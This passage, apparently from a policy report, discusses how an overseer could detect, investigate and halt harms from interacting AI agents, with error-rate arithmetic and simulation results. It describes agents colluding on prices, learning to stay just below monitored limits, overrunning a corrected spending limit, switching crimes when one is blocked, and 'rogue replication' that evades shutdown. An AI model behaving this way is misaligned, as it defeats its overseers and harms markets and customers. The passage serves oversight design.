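| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Simulated cyberattacks | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Requiring all five features on web pages reduced the wrong matches to 2.0%, but the search found only 86.3% of the marked pages. The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the conversations were synthetic and, in the other two settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have given the classifier more information. The cyberattack figure for wrong matches comes from only 150 sessions.

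Even a low rate of wrong matches can implicate many people. If 20,000 conversations were active in the time window, a 1.5% rate would produce 300 wrong matches. The search therefore gives investigators leads rather than proof. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, log each request so that auditors can check it, and review the matches before acting. The provider runs the search itself, so the party making the request doesn't see other customers' sessions.

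The main agents the protocol can't cover are those whose models run entirely on the deployer's own machines, because no outside provider has a log to search. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an openly available model this way. The protocol still works if a hosting company runs the same model. The Hugging Face intrusion is a borderline case because OpenAI was both deployer and provider. OpenAI could have searched for a planted signal, but only if it logged its internal tests as carefully as its customers' calls.

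When deployers run models themselves on rented computers, an overseer could look next to the cloud company for data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes access to cloud computing and hardware as a significant point of visibility. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask customers with very large deployments to show that they use identifiers or keep logs. This wouldn't cover a small deployment, or a model on a computer in someone's office.

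The protocol also starts with an agent that somebody has already noticed. It could have helped identify the agents inside Hugging Face's systems, but it could not reveal that forty heater retailers were pushing up one another's prices.

### How many interactions would the overseer see?

To find a pattern that nobody has reported, an overseer needs records from enough agents. Suppose 60% of agents report their interactions, and whether an agent reports has nothing to do with whether its counterparty does:

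Both sides visible: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

At least one side visible: 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%

An overseer can count orders or follow average prices using records from one side, but it needs records from both sides to notice that a retailer recorded an order for 50 heaters and the wholesaler recorded 500. If five agents handle a task in turn and each independently has a 60% chance of reporting, the chance that all five report is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. To see both sides of 90% of interactions, the overseer would need about 95% of agents to report, because 0.95² ≈ 0.9.

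The assumption of independence also overstates how much harm the overseer would see, because careful companies probably report more and cause less harm. If only 20% of the agents involved in harmful interactions reported, the overseer would see both sides of 4% of those interactions and at least one side of 36%. A marketplace that makes reporting a condition of entry would avoid most of this problem for the interactions it hosts.

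### Looking for patterns

The simplest way to use the counterparty field is to draw an interaction graph, with a dot for each agent and a line for each interaction. Malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent would leave a branching trail that an investigator could follow back towards the source. Reid and colleagues also suggest labelling data and instructions with their origin and passing the label along at each handover, so that investigators could confirm the route rather than infer it.

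There is little evidence yet on how well graphs work for real populations of agents. Reid and colleagues describe a proposal to map which agents influence which and look for places where capability is building up, but they say the infrastructure to do this in open environments doesn't exist. *Recursive Governance* (2026) tested a graph-based framework in simulation. Its monitor divides the change in an agent's behaviour by a threshold and flags the agent if the result is above 1. All ten healthy agents scored between roughly 0.6 and 0.9. But when the researchers set the threshold by a different statistical method, three of those agents scored above 1.2. The agents were no worse, so a poor choice of threshold would have put three deployers under suspicion.

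Correlation between prices is the obvious sign of collusion to look for. Chan and colleagues suggest it for pricing agents, and Reid and colleagues add matching changes in bids, supply and demand. The booksellers' prices would have stood out immediately, because each was a fixed multiple of the other. But heater prices also rise together in a cold winter, and competitive sellers should all react when their costs change. Prices that have settled at a high level and stay there, which is the outcome that worries economists most, may show no correlated movement.

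Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Forty retailers form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), so a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 39 pairs even if no retailer influenced another. An overseer might do better to look for the fading retaliation against price cuts that Fish and colleagues saw in their simulations, though it would need to see many cuts to distinguish that pattern from ordinary competition.

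Information-theoretic tests look for structure that simple correlations miss. In the number-guessing experiments described earlier, Riedl compared each group's real data with scrambled versions. One scramble mixes up which agent made which guess, removing any lasting division of roles. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own habits but breaks its coordination with the others. If the real data contains more structure than the scrambled data, the agents' behaviour probably fits together in some way.

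An overseer could scramble company records in the same way, but the tests would struggle to judge any one market. Riedl's strong evidence came from pooling 600 groups, few of which gave a significant result individually. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use such tests before they claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts. That standard is sensible for research, but an overseer can't run the heater market 600 times and pool the results. The computation also grows quickly with the number of agents. One of Riedl's measures examines every set of three agents, and there are 120 such sets in a group of ten and about 166 million in a group of 1,000.

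A positive result wouldn't show harm either, since some agents, such as those running a delivery network, should coordinate. An overseer would still have to find out what the group was doing.

The most realistic test so far checks for changes in behaviour. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the same questions to agents at different times and plot the answers as points on a map, with similar answers close together. They then check whether an agent's answers have moved further than random variation would explain. This requires no access to the agent's inner workings.

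The test used 99 simulated members of the US Congress, each a small language model with access to one politician's tweets. Between 2018 and 2024, their answers about public health changed most around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. The association with the pandemic's timing was statistically significant for these questions but not for questions about general politics, and it was almost zero for questions about sweets. The test therefore detected a real event, which most of these methods have not been shown to do.

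The test works only if the overseer can question the agents, and generating the answers for this fairly small study took about 126 hours on a high-end AI chip. In simulations, the test wrongly reported a change in 5% to 10% of the agents that had not changed. A variant kept these false reports to the intended 5% but was slightly less likely to detect real changes.

Model providers can also look inside the model. Some researchers train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise agents that are secretly colluding. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) warns that a probe can score well just by recognising the instruction to collude. A fair test includes agents that received the same instruction and refused, and then removes the instruction altogether. The researchers trained a collusive goal into a model so that no prompt mentioned it, and the probes still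 picked out those agents. This is encouraging, but an overseer without access to the models would have to rely on each provider to run the probes.

### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

Error rates that look small in an experiment become serious at the scale of an economy. Suppose agents have 10 million interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

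True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one alarm in 1,100 is real. If staff need ten minutes to check each alarm, a day's alarms would take nearly 1,700 hours, or a full day's work for more than 200 people. Staff would probably start ignoring alarms long before the volume got that high, as happened when Cloudflare's certificate monitor produced too many alerts.

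A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave about eight true alarms and ten false ones. But two detectors that use the same records will often make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the content of the flagged interactions or a customer complaint.

An overseer that tests whole markets would raise far fewer false alarms than one that tests individual interactions. If it checks 1,000 markets a day with the same false-alarm rate, it can expect about one false alarm a day. Testing whole markets also suits the harms that most need an overseer, such as price spirals, in which no single sale looks wrong. For rare harms that occur in one interaction, such as an intrusion, reports from victims may be more useful than any automatic search.

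### Who else could use the data?

Even a record that omits the content of messages can reveal a lot about the people agents work for. If someone's agent contacts a cancer clinic, a pharmacy and then a lawyer who writes wills, the contacts alone suggest a serious illness. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse such information, and that agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of their activity passes through a few companies. This objection is strong against a general register of everything agents do, but weaker against a register of companies' agents in particular markets. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing business uses over personal ones. They also cite the American futures regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size.

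Pooling data would also expose company secrets, since anyone with access to the heater retailer's orders could learn its suppliers, prices and sales plans. Seeing one another's current orders might even help rivals keep prices high. The overseer should therefore send members warnings without letting them browse the pool.

A central database of all this would also be a valuable target for thieves. Each company could instead keep its own detailed records, and the overseer could hold only an index of who has what, much like the arrangement drone service companies use for flight plans. This would slow investigations, and a company might lose its records or delay handing them over.

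Aggregation removes much of the danger by reporting totals instead of individual interactions. Hourly average prices would be enough to reveal the heater spiral. The overseer can also add a little random error to each total, a technique called differential privacy, so that the published figure reveals almost nothing about any one person. An error of around 20 would make no difference to a report that 20,000 customers have switched energy supplier in an hour, but it would hide three agents attacking a hospital. Totals also can't show which deployer to call.

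Privacy-preserving computation lets companies calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Suppose three energy suppliers lost 120, 80 and 300 customers this morning. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

Supplier A: 120 + 57 + 40 = 217

Supplier B: 80 − 57 + 146 = 169

Supplier C: 300 − 146 − 40 = 114

The overseer receives only 217, 169 and 114, which add up to the correct total of 500 because the random numbers cancel out. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can handle more complicated questions. But the companies must agree in advance on what to calculate, and the overseer can't explore the data when something unexpected turns up. It also can't easily tell whether a supplier entered a false figure.

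Tiered access keeps more of the detail but controls who sees it. Chan and colleagues distinguish totals, records without names and records with names, and they would also limit how many records someone can obtain. An analyst might work with nameless records every day and need an independent adjudicator's approval to learn a deployer's identity. The overseer can still trace a harm this way, but getting approval takes time, and people must trust the adjudicator to refuse bad requests. Even without names, a company's pattern of orders may be distinctive enough to identify it.

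None of these protections deals with agents that adapt to the overseer. An agent that earns more when its activity stays below a limit may learn to stay just below it without being told to. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact trigger points for limits on shared resources. But secrecy makes it hard for an honest company to comply with the rules or challenge a mistake. An overseer could publish what it measures and keep only the exact limits confidential, with an outside auditor checking that it applies them evenly.

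An overseer could also inspect random interactions that raised no alarm, since an agent can't learn to avoid a random check. If 2% of interactions broke a rule, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 violations. If only one in a million did, the overseer would have to sample 1,000 a day for nearly three years to expect to find one.

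## What powers to intervene would an overseer need?

An overseer that finds a harmful pattern can rarely stop it alone, because other organisations run the agents, models, marketplaces and payment systems. Most of its powers would therefore be powers to make those organisations act. The table sketches eight such powers, from mildest to strongest. No organisation holds all eight for AI agents today.

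| Power | Who carries it out | Evidence it should require | Speed | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for information | Deployers, model providers, marketplaces | A stated purpose, but no suspicion | Hours to days | Delete what turns out to be irrelevant |
| Warn | The overseer | A plausible pattern | Minutes | Send a correction |
| Require a fix | The deployer | A fault the overseer can demonstrate | Days to weeks | Withdraw the order |
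| Slow traffic | Marketplaces, tool servers, model providers | A measure that crosses a set limit | Seconds | Lift the limit when the measure falls back |
| Delay settlement | Payment networks, marketplaces | Unusual payments or orders | Before the payment is final | Release the payment |
| Suspend a credential | Its issuer, and every business that checks it | Records that tie the agent to the harm | Minutes | Reinstate it and notify those businesses |
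| Isolate a marketplace | The marketplace and the services connected to it | Signs that harm is spreading in or out | Minutes | Reconnect in stages |
| Halt a class of activity | Every platform that hosts the activity | A high enough probability of serious harm | Seconds to minutes | Restart in stages |

An overseer could start by asking the forty heater retailers for their pricing rules. If it found that some agents were adding a markup to rivals' prices, it could warn all forty, then require each retailer to limit how far its agent may raise a price without a person's approval. The warning alone might not be enough, because the retailers profit from the higher prices as long as customers keep paying.

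Slowing traffic gives people time to find a fault, though it doesn't remove it. The two booksellers' prices took about 52 rounds to peak, at one round a day. If Amazon had allowed each seller one price change a week, the same climb would have taken about a year.

Reid and colleagues recommend delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, and clearance periods in which a deployer can still cancel a deal. But a delay helps only if somebody uses it. If shopping agents just keep reacting to day-old energy prices, the swings between suppliers could get larger.

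Suspending an agent's credential only works if others check the credential after it is suspended. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A suspended agent could likewise keep trading with any business that checked its credential before the suspension and hasn't checked again.

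Isolating a marketplace is much easier if barriers are already in place. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose dividing a market for agents into sub-markets with restricted communication between them. For example, an agent in the sub-market for running code could reach the data sub-market only through a monitored gateway. An overseer could close that gateway at once, whereas isolating an ordinary marketplace means persuading every connected company to disconnect.

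### Circuit breakers for agents

The same paper, written at Google DeepMind and published in December 2025, proposes circuit breakers for such a market:

1. Software watches for signs of trouble in real time. These might be a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of a resource, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools.
2. If a measure crosses its limit, the software can act locally, by raising the cost of each transaction or limiting the requests that particular agents or sub-markets may make.
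3. For a wider problem, it can pause all non-essential activity.
4. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis.
5. Full operation resumes after the analysis has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, somebody has contained it.

The proposal gives no numerical limits and does not specify which activities are essential. Pausing an agent that orders a hospital's medicines may cause harm, unlike pausing one that compares sofas.

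Its restart rule is also stricter than that of American stock exchanges, which usually reopen after 15 minutes whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. Waiting for an explanation is safer if the fault would otherwise recur. But investigators took 147 days to explain the 2010 crash, and other investigators never established why some Spanish power plants disconnected in 2025. It might be better to restart in stages after a fixed time, unless a named person renews the halt and gives reasons.

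Stopping an agent may also leave its work running elsewhere. A purchasing agent might already have handed the delivery to a shipping firm's agent, which has received no notice of the halt. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every task that agents delegate. They also want a procedure for resuming work safely if analysis shows the interruption was unwarranted.

Three months earlier, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposed three tiers of oversight for such markets. AI overseers would watch the market, enforce basic rules and flag anomalies. Automated adjudicators would take the flagged cases, place temporary holds on accounts or transactions, and gather evidence. Human experts would decide only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

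The paper's closing recommendations describe two tiers instead. Automated systems detect a problem and immediately freeze the agent or quarantine the transaction, and the hardest cases then go to people. This version is faster, but it drops the separate adjudicator and with it a second check.

Both papers are proposals without experiments. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots on small, well-defined tasks, such as managing energy on a university campus or sharing out water in one farming district.

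### What happens in simulations

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports the closest test of a ladder of penalties. In it, 18 language-model agents produced, bartered and consumed three goods over 200 rounds, and 16 saboteurs gradually joined them, taking goods without delivering their own. In one version, an automatic regulator checked every agent each round. An agent that cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades, for instance, got a warning, then fines that rose in three steps, then a three-round suspension. Two clean rounds moved it back down the ladder.

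Honest agents gained an average of 1,288 points with the regulator and 1,209 without it. In the first 50 rounds, before the saboteurs arrived, they gained 318 points in both versions. In the last 50 rounds, with all 16 saboteurs present, they gained 319 points with the regulator and 283 without it. They did better, gaining 1,556 points overall, when they could hand a trade to a neutral program that carried out both sides, so that neither trader could cheat. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

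The regulator's rules also show how escalating penalties can trap an agent. The regulator flagged any agent that produced less than half the normal amount for three rounds in a row. A suspended agent couldn't produce anything for three rounds, so the rules, read literally, would flag it again for having been suspended. A real overseer would have to exclude suspended rounds when checking an agent's output.

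*Institutional AI* (2026) tested enforcement against collusion in a simulated market where firms choose how much to produce. Enforcing rules while the market ran made the agents less likely to divide the market among themselves than having no rules or only telling them not to collude.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared blocking harmful actions with punishing them afterwards. Ten agents, all running on a Grok model, lived in a simulated town where they could work, vote, and steal from or attack one another. When software blocked every crime before it took effect, no crimes occurred. When agents could instead report crimes and have the offender punished, a punished agent typically committed its next crime one simulated hour later.

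One agent, whose instructions told it to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes in that experiment. The arithmetic of the punishments was also too weak. An act of intimidation earned 80 points and a proven report cost 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes:

Expected penalty: 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points

Agents therefore still gained more from crime than they lost, even when every genuine report led to punishment. They would have had to report more than 38% of crimes (80 ÷ 210) to change that. The agent built for conflict might have carried on anyway, since it treated being reported as more conflict. An overseer should aim its warnings and fines at the deployer, who can rewrite an agent's instructions.

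Blocking worked so well partly because the town was simple. Each crime was a separate tool, so the software could recognise one without judging its meaning, whereas nothing marks a heater's price rise as harmful. Blocking one kind of act can also lead agents to turn to another. In a run that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. The researchers also had a stake in the result, because they had designed the blocking software.

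### When is a halt worth the risk?

An overseer will often have to decide before it knows whether the danger is real. Suppose it puts the probability of serious harm at p. A needless halt costs C. A justified halt prevents a net harm of H, which is the harm avoided minus the cost of the halt. On average, halting is better than doing nothing when:

pH > (1 − p)C

Rearranging this gives:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

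If a needless halt costs $2 million and a justified one prevents $50 million of net harm, halting is worthwhile on average when the probability that it is justified exceeds 2 ÷ 52, or about 4%. At exactly that probability, 25 out of 26 halts would be needless, and their total cost of $50 million would equal what the one justified halt would save.

The threshold changes if the overseer can slow the activity instead. Suppose slowing it needlessly costs only $0.1 million, and slowing it when the danger is real prevents $20 million of net harm:

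Slow rather than do nothing: 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 20) ≈ 0.5%

Halt rather than slow: (2 − 0.1) ÷ [(2 − 0.1) + (50 − 20)] = 1.9 ÷ 31.9 ≈ 6%

The overseer should slow the activity when the probability that an alarm is real is between 0.5% and 6%, and halt it above that. At 5%, halting is better than doing nothing, but slowing is better than halting. An alarm that is real only once in 1,100 times, as in the earlier detector example, would not justify slowing or halting.

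Both costs are hard to estimate. Lost sales overstate the cost of a halt if customers buy the next day instead, but a halt could disrupt a service that nobody realised depended on the agents. If a needless halt cost $10 million, the basic threshold would rise from 4% to 17%.

The harm prevented is even harder to estimate, because if nothing bad happens after a halt, people can't easily tell whether the overseer stopped a disaster or overreacted. There are also few past incidents to learn from. And if the agents carry on somewhere else, the halt prevents less harm than it seems to.

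The formula also assumes that the overseer must decide now. If the harm is growing slowly and ten more minutes would bring much better evidence, the overseer should probably wait.

The decision also depends on who pays. A marketplace might bear the whole $2 million cost of a needless halt but only $5 million of the $50 million harm, with the rest falling on customers and other companies. It would then halt only when the probability of harm exceeded 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%, which is far too late. A public overseer might halt too readily, because it doesn't pay for needless halts but will be blamed for a disaster.

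### Who would be liable for a halt?

The strongest power in the table, halting a failure across platforms, doesn't yet exist in practice. Reid and colleagues explain that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared services, such as marketplaces, identity providers and model registries. Parts of a solution are familiar, including stock-market circuit breakers, incident response teams and removing bad entries from a registry. But no standards body has brought the operators together to build a mechanism that works across platforms.

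It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt. Reid and colleagues leave this question to lawyers and regulators. A marketplace can write a right to pause trading into its contracts with sellers, but those contracts don't bind the sellers' customers and suppliers, who might sue over spoiled goods or missed deliveries. Rival marketplaces that jointly cut off a deployer might also face claims that they organised an illegal boycott. Whoever acts first takes most of this legal risk, even though everyone benefits from the halt.

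Legislators could protect operators who halt activity in good faith under an approved procedure, much as the task force on the 2003 blackout recommended for grid operators who cut off customers. But complete immunity would give operators little reason to avoid needless halts. Legislators could require operators to record their evidence at the time to qualify for protection, and a fund could compensate businesses harmed by a mistaken halt.

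### Wrongful halts and appeals

An overseer could also suspend an innocent agent, by mistake or on purpose. In their last experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform, kept the only log and judged every report. They then programmed that organisation to cheat. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which got an innocent agent punished, and rejected all 42 complaints about crimes by its own agents.

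The researchers repeated the experiment with a signed record that every organisation could check for itself, and all 55 false reports failed. They expected this result because the new rules gave the cheating organisation no say in cases against its rivals. The cheating was also scripted, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real host would abuse its position, but it does show why an overseer that can suspend agents shouldn't also hold the only copy of the evidence. *Distributional AGI Safety* similarly warns that whoever captured a market's central controls could disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons.

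Appeals need to be quick, because a heater seller that wins its case in April has already missed its winter sales. Under the three tiers in *Virtual Agent Economies*, people would see only the most difficult or important cases, so a small retailer with an ordinary complaint might never reach a human. A better rule would entitle any suspended deployer to a human decision within a day or so of asking, and would end the suspension automatically if the overseer missed that deadline.

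Appeals should also be cheap. Ng and Shen tested a complaints system that charged one point to file and fined agents two more for an invalid complaint. Agents rarely used it, and honest ones ended with 852 points, well below the 1,209 they gained with no system at all. They were already far behind before the first saboteur arrived, so the fees can't explain the whole gap, but they seem to have put off people with a genuine case as well as those without one. (The agents in question were programs, but a small business would face the same calculation.)

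The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their rules, and most platforms must let the user contest the decision. But those rights might not apply to a halt of all automated heater pricing, because it wouldn't be based on any particular seller breaking a rule.

### When two overseers disagree

Suppose a marketplace's overseer orders a retailer's agent to stop all activity, while a consumer regulator orders it to refund 3,000 customers immediately. The agent can't obey both, so it has to be clear before an emergency which order takes precedence. The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen showed why: one crew received conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller and its collision-avoidance system, and followed the controller.

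When overseers give conflicting orders, the simplest rule is that an order to stop takes priority. This works for most shopping agents, because a short pause rarely does much damage. But it would let any overseer, even a mistaken or corrupt one, block everyone else's decisions. A stop order could instead take priority for perhaps an hour, then expire unless a body named in advance confirmed it. If two overseers had paused the same agent, it would resume only when each order had been lifted or had expired.

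Stopping some agents is dangerous, so their deployers should agree with the overseers beforehand on a safe fallback. For example, a hospital's ordering agent could repeat its last approved order until a person takes over.

### Agents that no provider can switch off

A model provider can stop an agent by blocking the customer's account, but not if the deployer runs an openly available model on its own computers. An overseer could order that deployer to shut the agent down, but the order would have little effect if the deployer were hidden, hostile or in another country.

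The overseer would then have to cut off the services the agent needs from others. Marketplaces could refuse its orders, payment networks could decline its payments, and a cloud company could shut down any machine it rents. Together these steps would probably stop an agent from selling heaters, but not from sending malicious instructions to another agent on a private machine.

Suspending a credential has no effect on a self-hosted agent that never had one. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions the possibility of outlawing dealings with unregistered agents. This would make credentials far more valuable, because honest businesses would have to check them. It would also shut out hobbyists and small companies that had done no harm, unless registration were cheap and easy.

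Reid and colleagues describe an extreme case they call rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. They suggest that deployers limit an agent's resources, total spending and number of copies in advance, and avoid using models capable of replicating this way. Careless deployers are the least likely to follow this advice, though cloud companies and payment networks could impose spending limits on all their customers.

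## Who could be given the job?

Cloud companies and payment networks could already impose spending limits on agents. But nobody has a duty to check whether those limits work, or to detect problems that agents from many companies cause together. Giving somebody that duty would require a mandate, and a badly written one could leave the overseer watching the wrong things.

### What a mandate has to settle

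The most important choice is which interactions the mandate covers. It would be better to include any case in which agents of different deployers affect one another through a shared market, service or resource. A mandate to watch only communications between agents would miss the two booksellers and the forty heater retailers, whose software read one another's prices but never exchanged a message. This scope is extremely broad, so the mandate would also need a list of places where it applies, such as marketplaces above a certain turnover, and an exemption for people's personal agents.

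The mandate must also specify what triggers the overseer's attention. If the overseer has to suspect someone first, it will miss any harm that nobody has noticed. A sensible mandate would let it track a few measures continuously, such as hourly average prices, and require it to read complaints.

Next, the mandate must specify whether the overseer is allowed to act or required to. A competition authority can choose whether to look into heater prices, whereas a grid coordinator breaks the rules if it sees a problem and does nothing. An overseer that gets thousands of false alarms could not act on every alarm, but the law could require it to assess each serious alert by a deadline and record its decision, including a decision to do nothing. The overseer could still choose the remedy, and a reviewer could check the record.

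Funding the overseer need not be a large burden. If it costs €3 million a year and the marketplaces it covers sell €5 billion of goods, a levy of 0.06% would pay for it, or three cents on a €50 heater. Legislators should set the budget first and then divide it among the marketplaces, because under a permanently fixed percentage the overseer's income would rise whenever heater prices did.

Somebody also has to review the overseer. Courts can hear challenges to particular orders, but they rarely find out about alarms the overseer ignored, so an auditor should check a sample of those. If the overseer's mandate expired after perhaps five years, legislators would have to decide whether the body was still worth having.

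Lastly, the mandate has to work across borders. It could cover any marketplace that sells to a country's residents, wherever its servers are. If six countries did this, one marketplace could face six different limits on price rises. Banking supervisors handle a similar problem with "colleges", in which the supervisors of an international bank meet, led by the supervisor from its home country. For wider agreements, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the OECD-led Hiroshima AI Process. They add that new versions would have to develop principles for multi-agent systems.

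### The candidates

The table compares ten candidates by what they can see, what they can make others do, what they know, and what might tempt them to ignore problems.

| Candidate | View | Authority | Competence | Conflict of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sector regulators | One sector | Strong within that sector | Know the market, often have few AI specialists | Can grow close to the firms they regulate |
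| Government AI institutes | Their own tests and what companies share | Little | Strong on AI | Need companies' goodwill |
| Protocol foundations | The standards, not the traffic | Can change the standard | Strong on how agents connect | Companies that build agents fund them |
| Marketplaces | All trade on their own sites | Strong, by contract | Know their sellers | Earn more when sales rise |
| Cloud companies | How much computing customers use, rarely why | Can cut customers off | Strong on infrastructure | Some also sell models and agents |
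| Payment networks | Payments | Strong, by contract | Strong on fraud | Earn more when spending rises |
| Joint body of AI companies | Model calls, if members pool them | Members only | Strongest on models | Members judge themselves and their rivals |
| Supervised self-regulator | Whatever members must report | Strong if membership is compulsory | Can hire from the industry | Industry influence, with a public check |
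| New statutory body | Whatever the law allows | Potentially strong | Starts from nothing | Few at first |
| Stability committee | Its members' combined data | Can press or direct regulators | Borrows its members' staff | Members may protect their territory |

Sector regulators could start soonest because they already have staff and legal powers. But a personal agent might move its user's savings, change energy supplier and book a flight in one morning, and three regulators would each see only one of these actions. In Britain, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications already meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but it can't give any of them orders.

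In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would work through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the draft he released in June 2026 as an attempt to increase competition and choice in the market for agents. He has since introduced the bill, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Increasing the choice of agents is a different goal from watching how they interact, and the two could conflict if a right of access for agents made it harder for a marketplace to refuse a dangerous one.

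Government AI institutes have technical expertise but lack legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute probably understands agents as well as any public body does, but it mostly tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. If it fined a company, it might lose early access to that company's next model. It would be more useful as a technical adviser to a body with legal powers.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A, doesn't see the messages that agents send under those standards. But it could add a field for an agent identifier or a parent task to the standards, which no regulator can easily do. Developers could then supply the records an overseer needs with much less work.

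Marketplaces have the clearest view of interactions between agents and can intervene fastest, but they also have conflicting interests. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as a human customer. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Amazon has a reasonable interest in knowing which visitors are agents, but it also has its own shopping assistant. If it blocks a rival's agent, outsiders can't easily tell which interest is behind the decision.

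AI companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A body like this could connect the requests that one attacker sends to several providers, which would help detect harmful tasks split between models. But it would have no power over people who run openly available models themselves. It might also hesitate to announce that a member's largest customer was causing harm.

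FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, shows how public supervision can reduce this conflict. Nearly every firm that trades for the public must join it. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes violations, but the SEC approves the rules and can overturn the punishments. The supervision has to be real. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

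Compulsory membership is the hard part to copy. Brokers need a licence, but a heater shop doesn't need one to run an agent, and making every such shop join a professional body would be absurd. Legislators could instead require marketplaces, model providers and credential issuers to join, since there are far fewer of them, and make them responsible for their customers, as Visa makes acquiring banks responsible for their merchants.

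Legislators could design a new statutory body to fit the problem, but it would take a long time. Grid rules in North America became enforceable nearly four years after the 2003 blackout, even though NERC already existed and had rules in place. A body for AI agents would first have to hire staff, work out how to measure danger and obtain data.

### A committee that looks for gaps

Financial regulation had a similar gap before the 2008 crisis. Different authorities supervised different kinds of firm, and none had a good view of the risks the insurer AIG was taking with derivatives that promised payment if other companies' debts went bad. After the crisis, several countries responded by creating committees to monitor risks across the whole financial system.

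The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, one of the stronger examples, can make recommendations to Britain's main financial regulators and require them to comply or explain why they won't. It can also give them orders on matters Parliament has chosen, such as limits on mortgage lending. Its American counterpart, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, can recommend stricter standards for a risky activity, and the regulator concerned must adopt them or explain its refusal within 90 days.

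A similar committee for AI agents would identify harms that nobody is watching for and tell a regulator to watch for them. It would not read logs or suspend anyone itself. For example, if no authority tracks how retailers' agents respond to one another, the committee might direct the consumer regulator to collect hourly heater prices. This would require few new staff and leave the detailed work to people who know each market.

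The committee would be far too slow to stop a price spiral itself. It also needs somebody to direct, and agents that break out of one company's test and into another company's servers don't belong to an obvious sector. In that case, the committee might have to recommend that legislators give the job to a cybersecurity agency. Regulators may also come to the meetings mainly to defend their own powers.

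### What others have proposed

Existing proposals tend to describe the job in more detail than who should do it. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, sets out five areas for action in its memo *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*: identifying agents, evaluating how they behave together, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents, and creating incentives through liability, insurance and procurement rules. The foundation then held a seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), to discuss who was best placed to act in each area.

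*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that preventing systemic risk is a job for governments. It notes that most reports on agent risks come from consultancies and cloud companies, because organisations will pay to protect themselves, but nobody earns much by protecting the whole system. This is a good argument for public money and authority, though a government could supply both without running the monitoring itself.

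Reid and colleagues don't recommend an overseer, but they think a standards body with government funding may be the best choice for one part of the job, bringing people together on identity for agents in open environments. No such body has taken this on.

Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies, each with the authority to monitor a market, investigate incidents and intervene. Certified professionals could do the work, with help from automated systems. They also suggest "regulatory markets", in which licensed private companies such as auditors and insurers compete to check that agents meet public safety goals. Competition could keep costs down. But a deployer that chooses its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, so the licensing authority would have to check the auditors' work.

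Letting several bodies intervene reduces missed harms but increases mistaken halts. Suppose each of three overseers notices 70% of harmful patterns and wrongly wants to halt 2% of harmless activities, and their mistakes are unrelated. If any one of them can halt an activity, the share of harmful patterns missed falls from 30% to 2.7%, while the share of harmless activities halted rises from 2% to about 5.9%.

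| Rule | Harmful patterns missed | Harmless activities halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One overseer decides | 30% | 2% |
| Any one of three can halt | 0.3³ ≈ 2.7% | 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% |
| Two of three must agree | 21.6% | 0.1% |

It would make sense to let any one of three overseers slow an activity but require two to halt it. This arrangement helps less if all three use the same data.

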